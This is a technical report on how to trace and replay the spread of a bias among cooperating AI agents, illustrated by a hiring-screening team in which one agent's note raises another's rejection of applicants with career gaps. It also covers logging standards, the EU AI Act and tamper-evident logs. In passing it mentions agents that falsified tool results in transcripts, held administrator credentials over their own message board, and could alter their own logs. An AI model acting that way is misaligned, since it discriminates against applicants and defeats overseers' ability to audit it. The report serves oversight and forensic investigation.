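In the replays, n7 changed B, and either n7 or r3 was enough to change D. C had read only r3, and A had read only r3 before its rate rose on day 4, so the investigator can test r3 alone on both agents. The investigator still needs to find out why A wrote n7.

The investigator restores A to the evening of day 1, just before it opened web page p. In 20 runs A reads the page, and in another 20 it reads a neutral page of the same length. In 17 of the first 20 runs and 1 of the second 20, A saves a note advising against applicants with gaps. Reading p therefore raises the rate by 80 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52 to 91. Twenty runs per page are enough here because the difference is so large.

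Redrawing A's decision to save the note would have understated the note's effect on B. With page p still in its context, A writes a similar note 85% of the time, so B would usually have read similar advice. B's rejection rate would fall only from 30% to about 27% (0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 12%), although the note raises it by 18 points. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes this problem in models' reasoning and counts only the redraws that differ in meaning from the original. Doing the same for A would leave about three runs in 20.

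Multiplying the two effects gives an estimate of the page's effect on B. Page p made the note 80 points more likely, and the note raised B's rejection rate by 18 points, so the page raised that rate by about 14 points on average (0.80 × 18). This assumes that the page could affect B only through a note like n7, and that the other notes A might write would have no effect.

Replaying the whole team avoids those assumptions. The investigator would restore all four agents to day 1, replace page p, let them work until day 4, and compare the result with placebo replays that keep the page. This would also show whether the agents would have drifted anyway by another route. It takes far more compute, because each four-day run of the team counts as a single observation.

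## Checking that a replay reproduces the original run

In the replays, note n7 raised B's rejection rate by 18 percentage points. That figure applies to the original B only if each copy started in the same state as B on the morning of day 2. A copy that lacks a file or runs on a newer version of the model may respond to the note differently.

### What to restore

| What to restore | How a mismatch arises | How it shows |
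|---|---|---|
| The agent's context | The software shortens a note, drops earlier reasoning or inserts today's date | The request to the model differs from the one in the log |
| Files and services | A file, database or website has changed since the run | A tool returns a different result |
| Random number streams | The copy starts at a different point in the stream | Random events, such as tool failures, happen at different steps |
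| Order of concurrent messages | Two agents write at almost the same time and the order flips | The next agent reads the same messages in a different order |
| Model version and settings | The provider updates the model behind a name, or a default changes | Often only as a shift in the rate of the behavior |

Even editing the context can be difficult. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, each block of that model's reasoning is tied to one conversation. Anthropic's servers check whether anything before the block has changed, and an edit can fail this check with or without an error message. If an investigator replaces note n7 early in a session, the servers might treat the edited copies differently from the placebo copies. The investigator can avoid this by restarting B before it has written any reasoning after the note.

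Restoring files can fail without warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied old database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents, but the running software kept using the database it already held in memory. They noticed only because they compared the contents afterwards.

Luan and colleagues built a replay tool called SymTrace that checks the context, tool results and message order together. It records the order in which events actually happened, because a graph of who read what is usually consistent with several orders. During a replay, it compares each request to a model or tool with the request at the same position in the log. It returns the recorded answer if they match and stops if they don't. Everything runs live from the point that the investigator wants to change.

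SymTrace reproduced the original failure in 81% of replays, compared with 68% for restarting the whole task. The restored part of each replay always matched the log, so the remaining differences came from the live part or from mistakes in judging whether two failures were the same. In one case, Wikipedia's server refused a request during the replay that it had answered in the original run, because it had received too many requests. SymTrace's advantage over a restart grew from 10 percentage points when it restored two or three events to 26 when it restored nine or more.

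### Exact and distributional replay

An *exact* replay repeats the original run word for word if nobody changes anything. A *distributional* replay may differ from the original run, but it produces each outcome with the same probability as the original set-up.

Suppose a rejected applicant asks whether n7 was to blame. The rejection rate is 30% with the note and 12% without it, so at least 18 of every 30 rejections depended on the note, but the rates don't show whether this applicant's was one of them. To find out, the investigator would need to repeat that decision exactly, then repeat it with the same random numbers and a neutral note.

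Model API providers rarely make exact replay possible, but a distributional replay is enough to test what caused a drift, because a drift is a change in a rate.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score. Even then, the same request often gets different answers, because computers round their results and the order of a calculation can change the scores. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

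Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the varying order of additions mainly to changes in batch size, not to the parallel parts of a graphics processor finishing at unpredictable times, as many people assume. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which no single user controls. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then develops differently.

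The lab asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a similar change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

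Servers often save their computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it, which, like batch size, can change the output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this can happen even when each request runs alone. A replay that sends a long context all at once may therefore differ from the original run, which built the context up step by step. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results for identical inputs, but only with the same hardware type, software versions, number format and division of work between processors.

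An operator that runs its own model can now get repeatable output more easily. *Detent* (2026) notes that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have modes for it, and the developers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) made their model's calculations repeatable with little loss of speed. The effect on speed depends on the method. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output slowed a server with 11 requests by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of each batch, which produced 15% to 324% more output than making every calculation independent of batch size.

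Customers of a hosted model can't make these changes. Some providers have accepted a *seed*, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers used to choose tokens. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed doesn't prevent the rounding differences. On its documentation page *Create chat completion*, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at repeatable answers and marks as deprecated both the seed setting and the code that identified changes to its servers. Microsoft warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the code both match. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, so users can't set it to 0.

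Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four answers they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 answers matched. Four is a small sample, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed.

If a rerun takes a different path, investigators should treat it as a new run. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes a group simulation that was lost to a connection error and repeated with the same seeds. The new answers differed from those the group had already given, so the researchers kept the complete rerun separate instead of joining its ending to the old beginning.

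### Copies that match each other but not the live run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that copies restored from the same snapshot can all behave alike and still all be wrong. Comparing the copies with each other is therefore not enough to test the snapshot.

They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark with simulated tools that can fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot, let the live run continue and restored five copies. The copies had the same content hash as the saved state, and each process started with the same seed as the live run. The table shows how often the continuations differed:

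| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Copies with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Copies with the live run, after restoring the position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshot didn't record how many random numbers the live run had used. If the run had used 30 by then, its next tool call would depend on number 31, but each copy would start again at number 1. The copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, but at different steps from the live run. Comparing hashes couldn't reveal this, because a hash covers only what the snapshot contains.

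Investigators must therefore compare restored copies with the live run. If that is no longer possible, they can rebuild the state by repeating the recorded steps from the beginning, which matched the live run in all 24 cases. The final grade was the same in every case because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so comparing only the grades would not have revealed the mismatch in the restored copies. The test didn't include a language model, so it doesn't show how much a different pattern of tool failures would change an agent's behavior.

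### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an agent's behavior on its history should publish a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when nobody has edited the history. The reference can be the live run or one rebuilt from the recorded steps. The investigator must choose the required level of agreement in advance.

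For exact replay, the certificate gives the share of continuations that are identical when both runs use the same random numbers. For distributional replay, it shows that the rate of a named behavior in the restored runs is within a chosen margin of the rate in the reference runs. The investigator should also deliberately damage some snapshots to test whether the check detects the changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's hash check detected all 45 such changes, but this kind of test can't find anything the snapshot never included.

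The reviewers found no measured certificate in any of the replay methods they examined, including *DoVer* and *Causal Agent Replay*. They haven't yet applied the full standard themselves.

A distributional certificate can take many runs. If two true rates are both 30%, you need about 1,440 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 percentage points of each other, or about 360 for a 10-point margin. B's 12 rejections out of 40 on day 2 match the 30% rate in the placebo replays, but they are also compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 45%.

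The screening company could get better evidence by running a test copy of the team many times, saving a snapshot partway through each run, and comparing what the live agents did next with what agents restored from the snapshot did. This would show whether its snapshots work in general, but not whether it had recovered B's state on day 2.

### What counts as a match

A replay can match the original run in some respects and not in others. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much this matters, using all 71 failed runs from an old collection of AppWorld tasks. The agents had acted by writing code, which Liu and Lu reran unchanged and without calling a model.

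They replayed each run twice with the settings given for the original, and twice more with the random numbers also reset before every step. Both attempts had to match the original to count:

| What had to match | Original settings | Random numbers reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
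| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Under the strictest standard, the two methods differed by 26 runs. Most of this gap arose because the expiry times of login tokens (codes that prove an agent has logged in) had changed in the printed output. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed output, the gap shrank to four runs, in which the phone app's database really was different. One long run never finished, so its final state is unknown.

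The looser standard isn't necessarily better for an investigator. The recorded code kept running when the expiry time differed, but a live agent would read that time and might act differently.

Even the strictest standard missed some differences. In one case, both methods met it and left the same rows in the database, but their random streams were at different positions. When Liu and Lu then requested a password reset in each copy, the replies matched but the stored codes didn't. Giving both copies the same random numbers removed the difference. In another test on the same case, they logged out and tried to use an earlier login token. One copy accepted it, but the other refused it because its earlier token was identical to the one the logout had cancelled.

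With the original settings, only 1 of the 30 runs with at least two login requests passed the strictest standard, compared with all 41 of the other runs. These figures come from one old version of AppWorld and may not be typical. Liu and Lu found no mismatches in 12 runs they selected from another benchmark, BFCL.

For a drift, the most useful comparison is of the behavior itself, along with everything the agent read before showing it.

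### When the original can't run again

If the provider has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, nobody can measure what the original agent would have done without a suspected carrier. An investigator can still repeat the recorded tool calls, as Liu and Lu did, to check the results in the log. Together with the read records, these checks can support a claim that n7 reached B in time to influence it, but not an estimate of n7's effect on B.

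When an outside service has changed since the original run, the investigator can give the agent the service's original responses from the log. This works for page p if the log contains the text that A read. If it contains only the address, the page may have changed, and testing the current version wouldn't settle what effect the original text had.

Stored answers don't recreate changes to files. As Luan and colleagues point out, replaying a write's success message doesn't put the new object back in the service. If B later looks for that object, the replay fails for a reason unrelated to n7. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes how to rebuild a lost workspace from file contents in the log, filling gaps by inference or from public sources. The method then repeats the recorded tool calls, and a language model scores how closely each result matches the original. Low scores show which parts of the rebuilt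 workspace not to rely on.

A substitute model can show that a carrier can cause the behavior in some model. The investigator should first run the substitute with the history unchanged. Suppose it rejects 28% of applicants with n7 and 11% with the neutral note. Those rates are close to B's, which makes it more plausible that the note also changed B, though the two models could have reached similar rates for different reasons. If the substitute rejects 11% with either note, n7 may still have changed B, because B may be more easily influenced. In Vaid's experiments, models differed widely in how readily they copied a cheat.

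Changing the model can also change the context and settings. When a conversation moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to most other models, Anthropic's servers drop the earlier reasoning, but the request still succeeds. Default settings can differ too, such as reasoning effort, which defaults to "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and "high" on Claude Opus 5. An investigator should set such options explicitly and remove the old reasoning from both groups, so that the note is the only difference between them.

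## The records an investigation needs and the standards that define them

The screening company could replay A's first evening only because it had kept the text of page p and enough of A's state to restart it. An operator has to decide to keep such records before anything goes wrong. Wang, Sun and colleagues point out in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence the system never recorded.

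### What each record is for

Each task in an investigation depends on particular records:

| Record | Task it serves | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable agent identity | Counting the behavior for each agent | Two agents may look like one, or one agent like two |
| Full model input | Finding what an agent had read before it changed | Any earlier item could be the source |
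| Model output | Measuring the behavior and dating its onset | There is nothing to count |
| Read and write records for shared memory | Following a behavior through notes and files | The path stops at the memory |
| Links between sender and receiver | Following a behavior through messages and handoffs | A message has a sender but no known reader |
| Ordered times | Ruling out causes that came too late | Cause and effect may change places |
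| Model version and settings | Checking for a shared cause, setting up a replay | A provider's update can look like spread |
| Prompt versions | Checking for a shared cause, testing a suspected sentence | A new instruction can look like spread |
| State checkpoints | Restoring an agent for replay | The effect of a carrier remains a guess |
| Permissions | Ruling out items an agent couldn't open | Every agent could have read everything |

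The software should assign each agent an identifier, because names that agents choose can mislead. In the Hugging Face attack, two of the most important agents shared a name. The log should also number each session. If the software clears agent B's context every night, B starts day 2 with only its instructions and stored notes from day 1, and the investigator needs to know which notes carried over.

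The log should identify each prompt by a content hash of its text, since someone can edit the text without changing a label such as "version 3". It should also show when each agent began using the new prompt, which may not be until the agent's next restart.

Some records can stand in for others. An exact copy of B's input on day 2 contains its instructions and the words of note n7, so it can replace a lost read record or prompt file. Showing that A wrote the note still requires a write record. Permissions are a weaker substitute for read records because they show only what B could have opened.

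An operator who can't keep every record needs to know which ones matter most. Wang and colleagues suggest withholding one type of record at a time to see which conclusions fail. In a small example of this, Chen and colleagues found that judges identified fewer decisive steps without the agents' inputs.

### How much space the inputs take

Saving every input looks expensive because each one repeats most of the one before. Suppose an agent works for 100 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens to its context. Saving the whole context every time takes

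1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens.

Saving each new piece once takes 100,000 tokens. The log can then record each turn as an ordered list of references to the pieces in its input. Over *n* turns of equal length, this reduces the stored text by a factor of (n + 1)/2, or 50.5 here.

The references also take up space. At 4 bytes per token, the full contexts total 20.2 megabytes and the separate pieces total 0.4. If each reference is a 32-byte hash, the 5,050 references in the 100 lists add about 0.16 megabytes, which reduces the saving to about 36-fold. Storing only the changes from one list to the next brings it back to almost 50-fold.

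The difference grows in longer runs. Suppose 1,300 agents, about as many as METR had transcripts for, each produce 2 million tokens in turns of 1,000. Their model's context holds 200,000 tokens, and the software drops the oldest piece when it is full. Saving the full context at every turn would take about 2 terabytes, while saving each piece once would take about 10 gigabytes. Even the larger amount fits on one ordinary disk, so storage cost is a poor reason not to keep inputs.

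The log must store each piece of a request as the model received it. If the software shortens a tool result or summarizes old messages, the log should store the shorter text as a new piece and link it to the original. The operator can check that the pieces are accurate by saving a hash of each request as sent, rebuilding a random sample of requests from their pieces, and comparing the hashes.

Checkpoints of files take much more space. Copying a 5-gigabyte workspace at each of 100 turns takes 500 gigabytes. If about 20 megabytes change per turn, saving one full copy and then only the changes takes about 7 gigabytes.

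### What the technical standards cover

Most of these records already have standard formats. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes PROV, the provenance model that PROV-AGENT extends, and Trace Context, a way to pass trace identifiers between services. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines how software reports traces and has conventions for generative AI. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries tasks and messages between agents.

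| Text and status | Required | Optional | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV data model: W3C Recommendation since 2013 | The activity in a "used" record, the item in a "generated" record | The item used, times, the agent responsible | Defined fields for model settings, prompts, checkpoints and permissions |
| Trace Context: W3C Recommendation since 2020 | Identifiers for the trace and the calling span | Extra data from vendors | Agent identity, content, times |
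| OpenTelemetry AI conventions, version 1.38 (October 2025): in development | Type of operation, model provider | Agent identity and model name where they are available, settings, inputs and outputs if the operator turns them on | Which stored item entered which context, checkpoints, permissions |
| MCP, November 2025 version: published | Identifier for each request, name and version of the client software | Session identifier, extra metadata | Which agent within the client made the request, times, what entered the context |
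| A2A, version 0.3 (July 2025): published | Message identifier, role, content | Task and conversation identifiers | The sender's identity within the message, what the receiving model read |

The OpenTelemetry conventions and both protocols change often. An investigator should look up the versions the system was using at the time of the drift, since a field that exists today may not have existed then.

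PROV comes closest to the provenance graph described earlier. It has entities, activities and agents, which here correspond to items, model calls and agents. B's model call "used" n7 and "generated" r3. A separate relation records that r3 "was derived from" n7. Software can log the first two relations automatically, but the third is an inference, because a call can use n7 and generate r3 without basing r3 on n7. PROV's general "influenced" relation covers all the more specific ones, so an edge with that label isn't evidence of a causal effect.

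A PROV record can also be valid but useless for tracing. A "used" record must name the activity, but it may omit the item and give only a time. The company's log could then show that B read something at 9:00 on day 2 without showing that it was n7.

Trace Context works well when one agent calls another directly. The calling service sends a short header with an identifier for the whole trace and another for its own span, and the receiving service records both. When agents communicate through shared memory, no header links their traces. Agent A wrote n7 in one trace on day 1 and agent B read it in another on day 2, without either calling the other.

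OpenTelemetry can close the gap with a *link*, which connects a span to a span in a different trace. If the memory software saves the identifiers of A's trace and span with n7, it can add a link to that span whenever another agent reads the note. The AI conventions don't require this, so the operator has to build it in.

Operators who keep only a random sample of traces will lose most of these chains. Suppose a system keeps 10% of its traces, choosing each independently. If A, B and C worked in separate traces, the chance of keeping all three is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. Sampling is fine for measuring how slow a service is, but the origin of a drift may be in a single trace.

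The identifiers in the two protocols can also mislead. An MCP request identifier has to be unique only within a session, so request 7 may occur in hundreds of sessions. In A2A, a message's sender has the role "user" or "agent". An agent that delegates a task to another has the role "user", so an investigator could mistake its instruction for a person's. The web server's login records show who sent the message, so the operator needs to save them with it.

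### Logging standards and the EU AI Act

The texts above define formats. Two draft standards and one law tell organizations to keep logs, but none of them explicitly requires a record of one agent's influence on another.

The international standard in preparation is ISO/IEC 24970. The draft text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went out for a vote that ended in February 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that by June it had reached the final draft stage and its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment. The European editions are planned for publication in May and June 2027.

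In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The draft treats the records that matter most for tracing cautiously:

- Logging functions *shall* make it possible to trace connections between log entries, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.
- Entries *should* carry timestamps, and their order *should* match the order of events where this is feasible.
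- Logs *can* include information from interacting AI systems, such as handoffs of decisions.

The draft seems to require mostly information about errors. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, lists error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Such a log would be more useful for investigating a software fault than a drift, since nothing crashed or needed a retry when B rejected an applicant because of a career gap.

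The draft lists model drift and unwanted bias among the events that can trigger logging, but a record that begins when a monitor notices a drift begins too late to capture its origin. In the screening company, the first alarm came on day 2, and A had read page p on day 1. The system therefore has to log ordinary activity continuously, before anyone knows which part will matter. The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

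The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines traceability by what the law requires. Logs must describe the system's operation in enough detail for an authority or provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A team of agents could pass that check and still drift, because one agent's note can change another's decisions without any change to the product.

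Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This would help investigators more than a fixed number of months, because it ties retention to the time an investigation needs.

These drafts are meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, whose logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Three articles matter here:

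- **Article 12** requires that such a system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer to monitor the system. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it.
- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.
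- **Article 26** puts the same minimum on deployers for the logs under their control. They must also monitor the system and report serious incidents.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Software that filters job applications would normally be in the first group, so the screening company would have until December 2027.

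A regulator could argue that Article 12 indirectly requires records of influence. If agents in a hiring system can pass a bias to one another, that may create a risk, and the log must help identify situations that may do so. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the provider having recognized the risk. Little in either the Act or the drafts would prompt a provider to consider spread between agents if it had not already done so.

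The words "under their control" create a further gap. If A and B belong to different companies, each company may keep only its own agent's logs. A's company can show that A wrote the note, and B's company can show that B's decisions changed, but neither has to keep the record that connects the note to the change.

### How current logging methods compare

The same gap appears in research on agent logs. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies published from 2024 to August 2026. Only 16 are mainly about recording what agents do, while 47 are about analyzing existing logs. Within the 16, the survey found that links between agents and components are recorded less consistently than local activity such as calls to models and tools.

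Logging a message when it is sent and when it is received doesn't necessarily identify its sender. Suppose agents A and B each log sending a summary at 10:02, and agent C logs receiving one at 10:03. C's summary could have come from either A or B. A message identifier recorded in both the sender's and the receiver's logs would show which one sent it.

The survey found that permissions and reasoning are often missing too. Software can observe a tool call directly, but it has to look up the permission that allowed the call and attach it. Later analysis can try to reconstruct an agent's missing reasoning from its inputs and outputs, as the Watson system does. An investigator should label this reconstruction as an inference because the agent didn't produce it.

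Most of the 16 methods record events from inside the agent's own software, where the agent's identity and task are available. A few record from outside, such as AgentSight, which uses probes in the operating system to observe an agent's traffic with its model and its effects on the computer. Outside records are harder for an agent to falsify or avoid, but they contain less information about the agent's task, so someone has to match them to the right agent. Combining inside and outside records gives the investigator an independent check, but the survey found that few methods do this.

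Sixteen studies are a small sample, and they describe research systems more than widely used products. The survey's finding covers what researchers have designed loggers to capture, so an investigator can't use it to determine what a particular company's log contains.

### Protecting the log from later changes

A log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. For each entry eᵢ, the software computes

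hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where H is a function that turns any text into a short code, and hᵢ₋₁ is the code of the previous entry. Each code therefore depends on every entry before it.

Suppose the company's log contains three entries: A writes n7, B reads n7, B writes r3. If someone later deletes the second entry, the code stored with the third no longer matches. The person could hide the deletion by recomputing all the later codes, but that would change the final code. The company can detect the change if it regularly sends the latest code to someone outside its own systems. If it does this hourly, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries undetected.

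*Append-only storage* accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions. It helps only if the agents can't get administrator rights over it. In the July attack, agents held administrator credentials for the package store that contained their message board. The logging service should therefore run under a separate account, on a machine that the agents can't log in to, and accept entries in one direction only.

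A related structure, the *hash tree*, lets the operator prove that one entry belongs to a log without showing the rest. It combines the entries' codes in pairs, then combines the resulting codes in pairs, until one code is left. An investigator needs at most 21 other codes to verify one entry out of 1.2 million, which is about the number on the copied message board.

These methods can prove only that the log hasn't changed since the outside party received the code. They would not have exposed the falsified tool results in METR's transcripts, because those entries were already false when they were written.

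A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. To detect missing events, the investigator needs a separate count from a different system. For example, the company could compare the number of model calls in its log with the number on its provider's bill. If the log shows fewer calls, some are missing from it, but the comparison would not show what they contained.

A digital signature can show which key signed a log entry, but not which agent used the key if several agents share it. Only a replay can test whether the note changed B's behavior, however well the company protects its log.

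### Privacy and retention

The most useful records for tracing are also the most intrusive. Full inputs to the screening agents contain entire job applications, which may mention an illness or a pregnancy to explain a career gap. Messages between agents can reveal more private information than final outputs do. Wang and colleagues describe a study called AgentLeak in which private information passed through internal messages without appearing in the final answer.

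European data protection law requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Investigators want more data kept for longer, because nobody knows in advance which input will matter. The ISO/IEC draft leaves organizations to balance the two based on risk, and only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes should go into long-term storage, according to VDE's summary.

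Keeping logs for six months may not be enough for a system with long-term memory. The log has to cover both the time from writing a carrier to reading it and the time from reading it to discovering the drift. If A saved a note in January, B first read it in May and an applicant complained in September, the investigator would need records that are eight months old. A company that deletes logs after six months would still have the record of B reading the note but not of A writing it, so the search would stop at B. It would be safer to keep the write record for as long as the note remains in memory, and for the usual period after that.

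Several compromises reduce the conflict, at different costs to the investigation:

| Compromise | What the investigator keeps | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text early, keep identifiers, times and hashes | The path from agent to agent | What the items contained |
| Replace names with consistent pseudonyms | Most of the text, and which records concern the same person | An exact copy of the model's input |
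| Redact personal details before saving | The general content | Any effect of the removed details, and exact replay |
| Record in detail only after a warning | Everything that follows the warning | The origin, in most cases |

Deleting logged text early can work because carriers often last longer than logs. If n7 is still in the shared memory, its hash can prove that it is the same text B read. The OpenTelemetry conventions support early deletion by letting operators store message text separately and put only a reference in the trace. The separate store can then have stricter access rules and a shorter retention period.

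Wang and colleagues suggest recording more detail when suspicious behavior appears. This would help to show how a drift continues, but it is the least useful compromise for finding the drift's origin. Operators can also keep full records for a rolling period, say 90 days, and stop deleting them as soon as anyone suspects a drift.

The company can erase an applicant's data even though the log is append-only. It encrypts each applicant's data with a separate key, puts only the encrypted text in the log, and destroys the key when the data must be erased. The hash chain remains valid because the encrypted text hasn't changed. This fails if the applicant's details also appear unencrypted elsewhere, such as in an agent's notes, so the company needs its read and write records to find those copies.

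The investigator can often run the replays without real applications. To measure how n7 affects B, the investigator can use invented applications with career gaps, if they resemble the originals closely enough. The investigator needs a particular person's application only to answer a question about that person's rejection.

### What outside investigators need

Good records don't help outsiders who can't see them or use them. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, METR published a list of the access that independent investigators should have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes it:

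| Access | Use in tracing a drift |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, including in similar situations | Testing a suspected carrier by replay |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Following what each agent read and restoring its state |
| Interviews with staff | Learning about changes and decisions that the log doesn't contain |
| Running a language model over the training data to classify it | Finding out whether the behavior was already present in training |
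| Retraining without parts of the data, for a deeper inquiry | Testing whether those parts caused the behavior |

The last two are not in the record list, which covers only a system in use. They matter when the suspected shared cause is the model itself, as it may have been in July.

METR received only part of this access in August. It could read transcripts and interview staff but couldn't run the main research model. It had estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and it suggested that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

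Data protection rules can also limit what outsiders receive. According to VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, a third party may see logs only if it has the necessary permissions and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and later deletion. An operator can settle those terms with an investigator before an incident, so that negotiations don't delay the investigation.

Preserving the model needs the same preparation. A company may have good reason to shut down a dangerous model after an incident, but it can keep an encrypted copy, along with the software and settings used to run the model, for investigators to use on an isolated computer.

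## What current agent frameworks keep

Companies often build agents on an *agent framework*, a software library that calls the model, runs the tools and passes messages between agents. The framework's default settings largely determine which records exist when someone notices a drift. Four such frameworks are LangChain's LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit), Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, and Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen.

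### What each framework saves by default

The OpenAI Agents SDK traces every run unless the operator turns tracing off. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, the default trace covers model calls, tool calls with their outputs, and handoffs. As of April 2026, the SDK by default included the text of inputs and outputs in the trace and sent the trace to OpenAI's servers, according to OpenAI's *Tracing*. Tracing was unavailable to organizations with a Zero Data Retention policy, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their data.

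Even with tracing on, the exported trace may not contain everything a model read. In the source code shown in OpenAI's *Tracing module* as of December 2025, a model call can produce one of two kinds of span. A *generation span* exports the input, the output, and the model's name and settings. A *response span*, used for calls through OpenAI's Responses API, exports only the response's identifier. If OpenAI no longer has that response, the identifier can't be used to retrieve it. An agent's span lists its name, tools and possible handoffs but not its instructions, so it wouldn't reveal an edited prompt.

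Microsoft Agent Framework leaves out message text by default. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Observability* describes two settings that are off by default. One turns on tracing, and the other adds prompts, responses and tool results. Openlayer, which sells monitoring software, also says the operator has to turn on message text, but it describes tracing as already on. Its instructions use a different function name from Microsoft's, so they may apply to a different version. Microsoft's example trace includes an agent's instructions ("You are good at telling jokes") and counts of 26 input and 29 output tokens, but no messages.

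By default, the Claude Agent SDK saves a transcript of each session to the local disk, including the prompt and every tool call, tool result and response, according to Anthropic. It can also send telemetry, such as timings, model names and token counts, to a monitoring service. Telemetry is off by default, and even when it is on, it excludes what the agent reads and writes unless the operator changes further settings. An investigator should therefore ask for the transcripts first, and soon, because the SDK deletes old local transcripts on a schedule the operator can set. An unofficial guide, *How Sessions Work*, gives the default as 30 days. The EU AI Act will require logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

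A plain LangGraph application saves nothing until its developer adds a component. According to LangChain, a *checkpointer* saves the state of one conversation, or *thread*, and a *store* holds information that several threads share. LangChain's Agent Server handles this automatically. Traces come from LangSmith, a separate product that the developer must set up. In an example from Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logs, a LangSmith trace contains the user's question, the retrieved text and the model's messages.

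The table compares the four frameworks. "Unclear" marks a point that the documentation named above leaves open.

| | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Microsoft Agent Framework | Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Nothing, except on Agent Server | Traces with text | No message text; accounts differ on tracing | Transcripts, but not telemetry |
| Full model input | Messages, with LangSmith; the rest unclear | In generation spans only | Prompts, if the operator adds text | Messages and tool results; system prompt unclear |
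| Reads of shared memory | Retrieved text, with LangSmith | Text, if the agent reads through a tool | Text, if the agent reads through a tool and the operator adds text | Text, if the agent reads through a tool |
| Handoffs and sub-agents | Unclear | Names of both agents | Unclear | A transcript for each sub-agent; a joint trace with tracing on |
| Links across processes | Unclear | A group identifier, if the operator sets one | Unclear | Trace identifiers, with tracing on |
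| Model and settings | Model, with LangSmith; settings unclear | Both, in generation spans | Model, with tracing on; settings unclear | Model, with tracing on; settings unclear |
| Visible reasoning | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Resume or fork | Resume and return to earlier steps, with a checkpointer | Resume a paused run; forking unclear | Unclear | Both |
| Outside files restored | Not part of the saved state | Sandbox state, since version 0.14.0 | Unclear | Only with separate file checkpoints |
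| Place of storage | The developer's choice | OpenAI's servers | The operator's choice | Local disk |
| Time kept | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the storage | Reportedly 30 days |
| Can the agent alter it? | If it has access to the storage | Unclear | If it has access to the storage | If it can write to the folder |

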